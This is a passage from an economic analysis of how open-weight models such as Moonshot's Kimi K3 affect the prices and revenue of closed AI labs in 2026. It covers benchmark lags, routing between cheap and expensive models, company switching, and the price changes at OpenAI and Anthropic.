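Large buyers can also run K3 themselves. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* describes two ways to do this on chips rented from Amazon. A company that doesn't sell access to models owes Moonshot nothing for this. Suppose it pays the same for chips as a host that keeps its chips busy half the time and passes on a 30% fee. The company would save money by running K3 itself if it kept its chips busy more than 35% of the time, before counting any extra staff.

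But few companies have that much work for K3. A company would have to run about 3,250 of the agent's jobs a day before its bill at K3's list price matched the cost of the chips in the cluster described above. Analysts cited by Reuters also expect few customers to run the model on their own infrastructure.

Other open-weight models limit closed labs' prices more immediately than K3 does, and some have looser licences. In July 2025 Willison noted that Alibaba's Qwen models came under the Apache 2 licence and Z.ai's under the MIT licence, both of which let hosts sell a model without paying its maker. Alderson writes that dozens of companies host open-weight models, generally for less than a tenth of the frontier labs' price per token. This is much closer to textbook competition than K3's pricing is.

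That may change, since Alibaba is also seeking revenue shares from major users of its new open model, according to Reuters. But in October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Patience points out that Meta makes no money directly from it.

Moonshot faces the same calculation as the closed labs when its customers compare K3 with cheaper open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task around K3's launch, $0.90 less than K3. If a failure costs $20, K3 is worth the extra $0.90 if it succeeds on at least 4.5 more tasks per hundred. If a failure costs $2, it must succeed on at least 45 more. For routine work where failures cost little, DeepSeek's model therefore probably does more than K3 to limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge.

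## How far the best closed models stay ahead

How long a closed lab can charge a premium depends on how quickly open models catch up. Most recent estimates put the lag at two to six months, but they vary a good deal with the tests used.

### How many months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dated 3 December, gives the latest estimate. For each open-weight model, Raschka compares the day its weights came out with the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The scores are from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over time.

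Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no other open model had beaten its score. Claude Fable 5.2 led by then with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Moonshot's own customers had a shorter wait because they could use K3.1 Pro 12 days before anyone could download it.

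The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. K3 scored 157 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162. The table applies Raschka's rule to Epoch's scores as well.

| Open-weight model | Lag at release, Progress Index | Lag at release, ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 71 days | 33 days |
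| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 130 days | 34 days |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days | 144 days |

The two indexes disagree even on whether K3 was closer to the frontier than R1 had been. Small differences in score can also change the lag a lot. Llama's ECI lag is 33 days because it scored 0.2 points above GPT-4o, but it would have been 71 days if Llama had scored slightly lower. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for K3's score runs from about 155 to 160, which allows a lag of anywhere from three to seven and a half months even if the closed models' scores are exact.

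Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, before K3 came out, and found that the open models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

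The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174, about 12 points above Fable 5's score from June, which is roughly twice the usual pace. The comparison is rough because Epoch recalculates old scores when it adds new results, and its estimates for GPT-5.5 Pro differ by more than two points between two data sets.

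In June, open models' average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. That month, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, though Dborin, a founder of the host Doubleword, didn't take the forecast very seriously. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

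### Why the gap at work may differ

A lab can train a model to do well on public tests without making it equally good at other work. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests whose data isn't public. Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and thinks their makers may be tuning them more heavily to the public ones. If so, closed labs can charge a premium for longer than the public test results suggest.

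Long tasks can also turn a small difference in reliability into a large one. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, and that a single uncorrected error ruins the job. Over 50 steps, the first model would finish about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and the second about 36% (0.98⁵⁰).

| Steps in the job | 99% per step | 98% per step | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
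| 1 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 36.4% | 24.1 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 1.8% | 11.6 |

On a test of single steps, the models would score one point apart. On the 50-step job, a buyer who loses $20 from each failure would pay up to $4.82 more for the better model. At 200 steps both models usually fail, so the better one is worth less extra than it is at 50 steps.

The calculation leaves out that agents can often notice and fix their mistakes. If the weaker model fixed half of its errors, its 98% success rate would become 99%. More turns don't necessarily mean more failures either. On Artificial Analysis's office projects, K3 took more turns than GPT-5.6 Sol but did better work.

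A joint test by British and American government institutes found a wide gap between K3 and the most capable American models on a long task. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable American models completed it in six and seven. If all the steps were equally hard and any error ended the attempt, K3 would have been about 93% reliable per step and the American models between 98 and 99%. But K3 would then have completed only about 12 steps on average, and it actually reached step 17 on average. The steps probably varied in difficulty, or K3 recovered from some of its errors. The test covers only hacking, and the evaluators had turned off the American models' safeguards.

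Mozilla estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months on long tasks in general, using data from the research group METR on how long a task each model can finish half the time. It also concluded that neither open nor closed models can yet do tasks that take more than about twelve hours. If so, closed models' advantage in task length mainly helped with tasks of roughly eight to twelve hours.

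Benchmarks can overstate the gap for easier work. Buyers still have plenty of tasks that are about as hard as tests on which the best models now score about the same, such as the older Terminal-Bench. A buyer whose tasks resemble that test would gain little from choosing GPT-5.6 Sol over K3.

Fable 5 clearly leads K3 in professional work, by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2 according to Mozilla and by 61 according to Moonshot's launch table. On the usual Elo scale, leads of that size mean judges would prefer Fable 5's work in 59 to 63% of comparisons and K3's in the rest.

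### Paying for finished work

The most detailed case that customers buy value and not tokens comes from the financial data company PitchBook. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, argues that a cheap model which fails more often can cost more once staff time is included. The buyer retries until the model succeeds and pays for every failure along the way:

*Cost per completed task = (price per attempt + failure rate × cost of a failure) ÷ success rate*

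Rolfes assumes that each attempt uses 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens, and that each failure costs $17 for about ten minutes of staff time. Claude Opus 4.8 costs $0.60 per attempt. If it succeeds 90% of the time, a completed task costs $2.56. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 costs about $0.13 per attempt, but at a 75% success rate a completed task costs $5.83.

The ranking doesn't depend much on the $17 failure cost. Opus is cheaper whenever a failure costs more than $2.24 if the success rates are 15 points apart, or more than $7.93 if they are five points apart. Rolfes also notes that a model which misreads a task will often misread it again, so assuming that retries are independent makes the cheap model look better than it is.

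But the success rates are assumptions, and the note includes no Chinese model, though K3 had come out four days earlier. At K3's list price, the same attempt costs $0.36. The table shows how often the two Anthropic models would have to succeed to match K3's cost per completed task, assuming K3 succeeds 90% of the time.

| Cost of a failure | K3's cost per completed task | Success rate Opus 4.8 needs | Success rate Fable 5 needs |
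|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.62 | 99.2% | over 100% |
| $17 | $2.29 | 91.2% | 94.4% |
| $100 | $11.51 | 90.2% | 90.8% |

If a failure costs $17, Rolfes's own figure, Opus 4.8 needs to lead K3 by only 1.2 points to justify its price. It probably lacked even that lead, since K3 scored slightly higher on the Intelligence Index and clearly higher on office projects. Fable 5 did better than K3 on most tests and could plausibly justify its price where failures are expensive, but where a failure costs $2, it couldn't do so even if it never failed.

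The table favors K3 by assuming that all three models use the same number of tokens. On the office projects, K3 used so many tokens that it cost more per task than Opus 4.8. The principle that buyers should pay for finished work therefore holds up, but it doesn't always favor Anthropic. Rolfes says the analysis would change if independent tests showed cheap models within two points of expensive ones at scale. K3 may already have met that condition against Opus 4.8 on quality, though not reliably on cost.

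Rolfes also said that if Anthropic or OpenAI cut the price of its flagship by 15% or more before 31 August, the market had entered a price war. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, 20% below Fable 5. But that was in November, after the deadline.

### How long a lead lasts

People who expect commoditization can accept all of this and still argue that no model stays ahead for long. K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index when it came out in October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). But the gap reopened within six weeks, and by 4 December K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). Some of that gap may come from the newer version of the index, which also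 lowered K3.1 Pro's score.

A closed model's lead over other closed models is often even shorter. Between 11 December 2025 and 9 June 2026, four models in turn held the record on Epoch's index, each for four to eight weeks. All four were OpenAI's, though, so a customer who wanted the top-scoring model could have stayed with one company for those six months.

Most work may not need the best model. Mowshowitz is very enthusiastic about Fable 5.2 but finds it no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. He recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work.

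But customers who don't need the best model can also choose a cheaper closed one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 156 on Epoch's index, within the margin of error of K3's 157. Its list price in July was $1 for input and $6 for output, well below K3's. A customer who didn't need a model as good as Fable 5 could have saved more by switching to Luna than to K3, if the two used similar numbers of tokens. OpenAI would then have had the customer's business but earned less per token than on its flagship.

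According to another Interconnects article, closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and the cost of a task drops sharply once an open model with a permissive licence can do it. The premium can therefore last on the newest tasks while it disappears on older ones. Its size then depends on how much buyers will pay for those newest tasks.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and the lab can charge a premium only until an open model catches up. The lab needs to recover the $1 billion from what it earns above serving cost. In the middle column, these earnings stop when the lead ends. In the last column, the lab sells the model for a full year, earning a fifth as much per month after the lead ends.

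| Length of the lead | Needed per month, no earnings afterwards | Needed per month during the lead, with smaller earnings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $333m | $208m |
| 4 months | $250m | $179m |
| 6 months | $167m | $139m |

Customers also take time to adopt a new model. If sales build up evenly over the first month, the lab loses half a month's earnings, which is a sixth of what it could have earned during a three-month lead, or a twelfth during a six-month lead.

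Whether three months is enough depends mostly on the lab's size, and short leads hurt small labs most. Rolfes put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion in July, or about $3.9 billion a month. Recovering $1 billion in three months would take about 9% of its revenue over that period, which seems manageable. Recovering $10 billion would take 85%, before paying for anything else except serving. A lab with $2 billion in annualized revenue would take in only $500 million over three months, so it couldn't recover even the $1 billion.

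A lab can keep charging a premium by releasing a new model each time open models catch up with its last one. If each model costs $1 billion, the lab spends $2 billion a year when catching up takes six months and $4 billion when it takes three. Open models can therefore reduce a lab's operating margin without forcing it to cut prices, because the lab has to spend more on development to keep the same premium.

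Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so they may have unreleased models in reserve. A lab can't charge a premium for a model it hasn't released, but if it has one ready, it can restore its lead soon after an open model catches up.

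## How much work buyers have moved to cheaper models

Buyers have moved a good deal of their work to cheaper models, but a much smaller share of their spending. Most of the companies that moved work still pay Anthropic or OpenAI for harder tasks, and many chose a cheaper American model over a Chinese one.

### How routing works

Routing means sending each task to the cheapest model expected to do it well enough. A typical system works in four steps:

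1. A small model or a set of rules classifies the task. Tasks that look very hard go straight to the expensive model.
2. The cheap model tries the rest.
3. The system checks the result, for example by running a program's tests or asking another model to grade the answer.
4. Tasks that fail the check go to the expensive model.

The savings depend heavily on the third step, checking K3's work. In the earlier example, trying K3 first and passing its failures to Fable 5 cut the average price per task from $2.75 to $1.49, but only if the buyer noticed every failure. If a free check catches only three quarters of K3's failures, the price falls further, to $1.35, because fewer tasks reach Fable 5, but the share of tasks done correctly drops from 90% to 87.5%. Routing then beats using Fable 5 for everything only if a failure costs the buyer less than about $56. A company with good automatic tests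 can therefore route far more of its work than one that discovers its mistakes weeks later.

Some systems instead split a single job between models. An expensive model plans the work and cheap models carry it out, or a cheap model does the work and calls an expensive one for advice.

### Cursor's database test

The best-known example comes from the coding company Cursor. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, the company's own account, says Cursor had groups of agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code or the internet. ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) describes the test as building a web browser, but that was an earlier Cursor project. The table shows the test's costs, as given in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

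| Planning model | Working model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and the two mixed teams all eventually passed every query in a large test suite. Cursor only informally graded the runs that used Opus or Fable alone.

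Composer's share of the cheapest run's cost was $411, so Opus cost about $928. If the buyer would otherwise have used Opus for everything, Anthropic's revenue from the job fell by 82%. But if the buyer would otherwise have used GPT-5.5, OpenAI lost the whole $10,565 and Anthropic gained $928.

Most of the gap between $1,339 and $10,565 came from the number of tokens used. According to The Decoder, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the cheapest run 2.6 billion, so GPT-5.5 cost only about 40% more per token on average. Grok 4.5, a closed American model, did the whole job for $1,928, so a buyer could have saved most of the money without using Chinese weights. The agents also had an 835-page manual to work from, and few buyers can provide instructions that complete.

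Cursor says it built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, the same Chinese open-weight model from Moonshot that it used for Composer 2. It charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. In one comparison, an average coding task cost $0.44 with Composer in its faster, more expensive mode and $4.14 with Claude Code running Opus 4.7, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor, which SpaceX has since bought, is now training a much larger model from scratch, so it may stop using Kimi.

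### Legal work and data analysis

The Wall Street Journal, as cited by ChinaTechNews, reported in July that the legal software company Harvey had trained Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for its own use and let it call Fable 5 when a task looked hard. Harvey had reason to keep Fable available. When Artificial Analysis ran a version of Harvey's legal benchmark, Fable 5 met every requirement on 14.2% of tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 each did so on 7.5%.

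The model host Fireworks AI tested a similar arrangement on 100 of Harvey's legal tasks, with the older GLM-5.1 calling Opus 4.7 for advice. GLM-5.1 determined when to call Opus 4.7, and did so an average of 0.83 times per task. The table shows Fireworks AI's results and adds the cost per task that met every requirement.

| Set-up | Tasks fully passed | Total cost | Cost per passed task |
|---|---|---|---|
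| Kimi K2.6 with extra legal training | 15 | $84 | $5.60 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | $121 | $10.08 |
| GLM-5.1 with advice from Opus 4.7 | 18 | $368 | $20.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | $560 | $50.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | $954 | $68.14 |

Fireworks sells this kind of service. A difference of a few tasks in 100 could easily be chance, but the cost differences are too large for that. Asking Opus for advice added at most $247 to the bill, so Anthropic would have earned about a quarter of what it would have from Opus alone.

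Harvey says its specially trained GLM-5.2 gave slightly better answers than the strongest alternatives when reviewing large sets of documents, at about a tenth of the cost. In August the company introduced Harvey Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 with extra legal training. The training used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months. At the $4 an hour per chip assumed earlier, that would cost around $860,000, far less than developing a frontier model. But Tenet was still a research preview, and Harvey hasn't said how much of its customers' work now runs on open models.

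Hex, which makes data analysis software, began offering Kimi K2.7 on American servers in July. In Hex's tests, Opus 4.7 cost 2.22 times as much per task as Kimi but took 35% less time. Kimi did better on hard analysis, partly because it rechecked its work more. Opus scored eight percentage points higher when the models had to navigate a company's data on their own. Hex first described Kimi's work as "Opus-level", but its *Research Blog* now calls it "near-frontier". Hex hasn't published how many customers chose Kimi, so its example is evidence that buyers have a cheaper option, but we can't tell how many took it.

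### Companies that switched

Other companies have reported actual savings. Lindy, an AI startup with 25 employees, was spending more on model access than on salaries. In June it replaced Claude with DeepSeek V4 as its default model and reported that the cost of running models fell by about 95%, according to 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). The success rate stayed the same, though responses were slightly slower. Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for its engineers, and its AI spending fell by nearly half while its token use kept growing.

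*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The communications company Telnyx switched models after Anthropic stopped letting customers run outside agent software on flat-rate subscriptions. Paying by the token would have cost Telnyx about $100,000 a day. ChinaTechNews reports that Z.ai's models now run the company's 1,400 agents, but Fable still plans the work and GPT-5.6 Sol reviews it.

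These companies show that a buyer can move most of its routine work to cheaper models, but not how many buyers have done so, because a company that tried a cheap model and gave up has little reason to announce it.

### Tokens and spending on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's public rankings are the usual evidence for a mass move to Chinese models. In the week of 2 to 8 November, Chinese models processed 116 trillion of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens, or 55%. That was their 28th week in a row ahead of American models, according to 凤凰网科技.

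Liu (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models in August were Chinese, but that Chinese models led spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. That month, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's share at about 12% of tokens and roughly half of spending. If those shares are right, Anthropic's customers paid around seven times as much per token as everyone else on the platform.

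Agents produce about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic, and a single agent job can use millions of tokens. OpenRouter cautions that token volume doesn't directly measure requests, users or spending, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

OpenRouter's users aren't typical buyers either. The service suits developers who want to compare or combine many models, while a company that has settled on Claude or GPT usually buys from the lab or a large cloud provider. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, put OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at 1 to 2% in February, but didn't explain how it got that figure.

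OpenRouter also misses a lot of open-model use. Fireworks says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. All of OpenRouter handled 30 trillion a day in early November. More than 95% of Fireworks' traffic comes from models specialized on customers' data, which a public ranking would hardly capture.

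### What American companies pay for

Morning Consult surveyed about 400 American decision-makers for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures between 8 and 26 September. Together, they oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending. The table combines figures from 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026) and 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens, September 2025 | 11% | 89% |
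| Share of tokens, September 2026 | 19% | 81% |
| Share of model spending, 2025 | 6% | 94% |
| Share of model spending, 2026 | 4% | 96% |
| Average price per million tokens, 2026 | $0.13 | $0.70 |

Chinese models accounted for 89% of the spending on open models, or about 3.6% of all model spending. Kimi alone accounted for 61% of the spending on open models, or about 2.4% of the total. Some of this money goes to the American hosts that run the models.

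Menlo is an investor in Anthropic (财联社, *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司*, 2026), so it has an interest in showing that customers still pay for closed models. Its figures are at least internally consistent. If 19% of tokens are priced at $0.13 and 81% at $0.70, the cheaper tokens make up about 4% of spending.

The rise to 19% may also be a recovery. Menlo's December 2025 report found that open models' share had fallen from 19% to 11% in a year, according to State of AI's *Executive Summary*. If both reports measured the same thing, open models have regained their 2024 share, with Chinese models now in place of Meta's Llama.

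The same figures give an upper bound on the revenue closed labs have lost directly. If companies had bought every open-model token from a closed lab at $0.70, the closed labs would have earned about 23% more. The true loss must be smaller, because companies wouldn't have bought all those tokens at more than five times the price. The estimate leaves out any price cuts the labs made to keep customers.

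Payment records support this. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, tracks what its American customers pay for AI. Its closest measure of open-model use is the share of AI-buying companies that pay for platforms such as OpenRouter or Fireworks. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that this share rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports 6.4% for August.

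Of the companies using these platforms in June, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 85.8% paid OpenAI. The median company in this group spent $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the median AI-buying company. Ramp concludes that cheap models aren't replacing the American labs and may let heavy users do more with AI.

Ramp's measure can overcount companies that use open models, because the platforms also sell closed models and some of the 6.4% may use only those. It can also miss companies that use Kimi through Cursor's Composer or K3 through Amazon, because they appear as customers of Cursor or Amazon.

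The research firm IDC found much wider use. Of 260 decision-makers at American companies with more than 1,000 employees, 47% said they used a Chinese model for at least one purpose, and one in five reported extensive use, according to ChinaTechNews. These results don't necessarily conflict with Ramp's, because IDC asked only large companies, and one small project is enough to count as use.

### Moving to cheaper American models

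Ramp's records show a larger shift toward the American labs' own cheaper models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. By early September, the average price businesses paid per million tokens had fallen to $0.68, 41% below its March peak. Ramp attributes the growth in use to cheaper models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, and says open and Chinese models don't seem to be driving these trends. Some companies had made the cheaper models the default for all staff.

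The labs keep these customers, and the best models still bring in most of the money. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% the month before. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, so a few dozen large customers routing their work as Coinbase did would affect the labs' revenue more than thousands of small ones doing the same.

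### How use responds to price

Whether lower prices hurt the labs depends on how much more customers buy. In Menlo's survey, the average price of open-model tokens fell by a factor of 3.3 in a year, and companies used 22.5 times as many. Lower prices don't explain all of that growth, because use of closed models also grew 12.1-fold, even though the survey's spending shares imply that closed tokens became only about a fifth cheaper.

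Comparing open and closed models removes some of the effect of general growth in demand. Relative to closed models, the price of open tokens fell by a factor of about 2.7, and companies' use of them grew by a factor of about 1.9. This substitution was too weak for open models to keep their share of spending, as spending on them rose nearly sevenfold while spending on closed models rose about tenfold. This is only a rough estimate of how buyers respond to price, since both kinds of model also improved during the year.

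More recent figures are worse for the labs. Kharazian reports that the average token price fell 21% in a month, while businesses' AI spending rose 1.65% in October. Both figures can hold only if token use grew by about 29%, which means the extra use barely made up for the lower prices. Part of the price drop probably came from buyers choosing cheaper models, which lowers the average even if no lab changes its prices.

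### What keeps buyers from switching

A company that sends data to a model hosted in China has to consider who can read the data and whether its contracts and privacy rules allow the transfer. American hosts remove much of that problem because they can run the weights on their servers without sending any data to Moonshot. Fireworks offers K3 on servers only in the United States and doesn't retain customers' data, according to Sacra.

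Buying from an existing supplier also makes approval easier. In August the data company Snowflake added models from DeepSeek and Z.ai and let customers route tasks to them automatically. In Semafor's *Momentum builds for Chinese models* (2026), its head of security, Mayank Upadhyay, said Snowflake had reduced worries about privacy and political bias by hosting the models itself and adding safeguards. In July none of the three largest American clouds directly supported the leading Chinese open-weight models, so Amazon's later addition of K3 removed an obstacle for its customers.

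Even if a Chinese model is hosted in America, a buyer's security team may worry about how the developer trained it, and proposed restrictions on Chinese models add a risk that the buyer will have to switch back. Igor Marchal of the research firm Gartner warned that companies publicly naming a Chinese model could face suspicion, damage to their reputation and resistance from customers' purchasing departments.

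Switching also takes engineering work. Instructions and tools that suit one model may not suit another, and Hex had to adapt its software to Kimi. Hex's version of K2.7 can hold 256,000 tokens at a time, compared with a million for the leading closed models, so it has to summarize long sessions more often and may lose details. According to 观察者网, only 10% of AI developers give open models extra training, and 91% of those rely on outside partners to do it. Customers also have a reason to stay because the labs offer free credits and discounts.

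Data rules favor open models for some buyers. Harvey warns that using Fable may involve handling data differently than it has promised its customers. Eligible customers can use Fable without Anthropic keeping their data, but only under a temporary exemption. A company that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't need a lab to grant that exemption.

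## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have changed their prices

OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices in the second half of 2026. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest line of models by about 90%. It also cut its flagship's price in August, but launched a more expensive flagship in September. Anthropic left its cheapest model's price alone and did not change the list price of its best model until November. Google temporarily sold several models at half price.

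### The changes in order

The table lists the main changes in dollars per million tokens, input price first, with K3's own prices for comparison.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI | Announces GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 / $30, Terra at $2.50 / $15, Luna at $1 / $6 |
| 30 June | Anthropic | Launches Sonnet 5 at $2 / $10, due to rise to $3 / $15 on 1 September |
| 16 July | Moonshot | Launches K3 at $3 / $15 |
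| 24 July | Anthropic | Launches Opus 5 at $5 / $25, the same as Opus 4.8 |
| 30 July | OpenAI | Cuts Luna to $0.20 / $1.20 and Terra to $2 / $12 |
| 10 August | Anthropic | Drops the planned rise for Sonnet 5 |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Cuts Sol to $4 / $20 as a promotion |
| 3 September | OpenAI | Launches GPT-6 Astra at $10 / $50 |
| 22 September | OpenAI | Launches GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 / $0.50 and GPT-6 Sol at $2 / $10 |
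| By 4 October | Anthropic | Sells Opus 5.5 at $4 / $20 and Sonnet 5.5 at $2 / $10 |
| 23 October | Moonshot | Launches K3.1 Pro at $2 / $10 |
| By 6 November | OpenAI | Sells GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 / $5 |
| November | Anthropic | Launches Fable 5.2 at $8 / $40, down from $10 / $50 |
| By 21 November | OpenAI | Sells GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 / $40 |

Reports of price cuts began a month before K3. On 15 June, Caixin's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026) described a "wave of price cuts" among the AI giants and cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering large cuts because Anthropic might make them too. OpenAI then announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, with launch prices quoted by Willison (2026). It said the middle size, Terra, was competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reported that Anthropic similarly presented Sonnet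 5 as approaching Opus 4.8 at a lower price.

Anthropic first offered Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 as an introductory price, then made that price permanent on 10 August without explaining why. The Decoder's comparison at K3's launch used the planned price of $3 and $15, which made K3 look as cheap as Sonnet 5, but customers were paying a third less per token for Sonnet 5.

The offer was less generous than it looked because, as Willison points out, Sonnet 5 splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 did. At $2 and $10, the same text cost about 13% less than on Sonnet 4.6, which was priced at $3 and $15. With the planned rise, it would have cost about 30% more than on Sonnet 4.6, so by dropping the rise Anthropic mostly avoided a price increase.

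OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship in August, by 20% on input and 33% on output. The cut was due to last until at least 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), and OpenAI later extended it to the end of the month. If a promotion counts, the cut met Rolfes's condition for a price war, a flagship cut of at least 15% before 31 August. It probably should count, since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol a month later at half the promotional price, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026).

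### Which models became cheaper

List prices for input and output leave out cached input, which makes up most of an agent's input. The next table therefore gives the cost of the agent's job from the earlier examples, excluding the charge for storing text in the cache. The autumn prices come from OpenAI's price lists, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the older Claude prices from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026).

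| Line of models | Earlier model | Later model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | GPT-5.6 at launch, $0.68 | GPT-6, $0.06 | −91% |
| OpenAI Terra | GPT-5.6 at launch, $1.70 | GPT-6.1, $0.54 | −68% |
| OpenAI Sol | GPT-5.6 at launch, $3.40 | GPT-6.2, $1.08 | −68% |
| OpenAI Astra | GPT-6, $6.30 | GPT-6.2, $4.32 | −31% |
| Anthropic Haiku | 4.5, $0.63 | 4.5, $0.63 | 0% |
| Anthropic Sonnet | 4.6, $1.89 | 5.5, $1.26 | −33% |
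| Anthropic Opus | 4.8, $3.15 | 5.5, $2.16 | −31% |
| Anthropic Fable | 5, $6.30 | 5.2, $3.96 | −37% |

OpenAI's price changes fit the commoditization argument well. OpenAI cut prices most for Luna, which competes with the cheapest open models, and least for Astra, which has no close open competitor. Anthropic's changes don't fit the argument, because Anthropic left the price of Haiku, the Claude model most exposed to cheap open models, unchanged and cut Fable's the most. Sonnet's price cut shrinks to about 13% if Sonnet 5.5 splits text into tokens the way Sonnet 5 does.

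Anthropic may have cared less about Haiku. Haiku 4.5 accounted for 1.0% of American businesses' spending on Anthropic's models in July, according to a Ramp breakdown quoted by Willison, compared with 40.8% for the Opus models and 13.2% for the Sonnet models. The listed models add up to only 63%, so the true shares may be higher. Cutting Haiku's price would have cost Anthropic little and gained it little. The cut to Opus mattered much more, and K3 competed most directly with Opus, since it scored about the same as Opus 4.8 when K3 launched.

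Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable from June until November. But when it moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, it cut the price of cached input from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. That lowered the cost of the agent's job by 21%, from $6.30 to $4.95, without changing the two prices that most comparisons quote. OpenAI made a smaller cut to its cached input price, from a tenth of the normal input price on GPT-6 Sol to a twentieth on GPT-6.1 Sol. As a result, the job costs $1.08 on GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.26 on K3.1 Pro, although both have list prices of $2 and $10.

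The price of OpenAI's best model has risen since the summer. In July that model was Sol, which cost $5 for input and $30 for output. Astra replaced it as the best model in September, at $10 and $50. OpenAI defended the price by saying that Astra completes tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. Even after the November cut, Astra costs more per token than Sol did in July, but a buyer content with what was best in the summer now pays much less.

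### Google's temporary discounts

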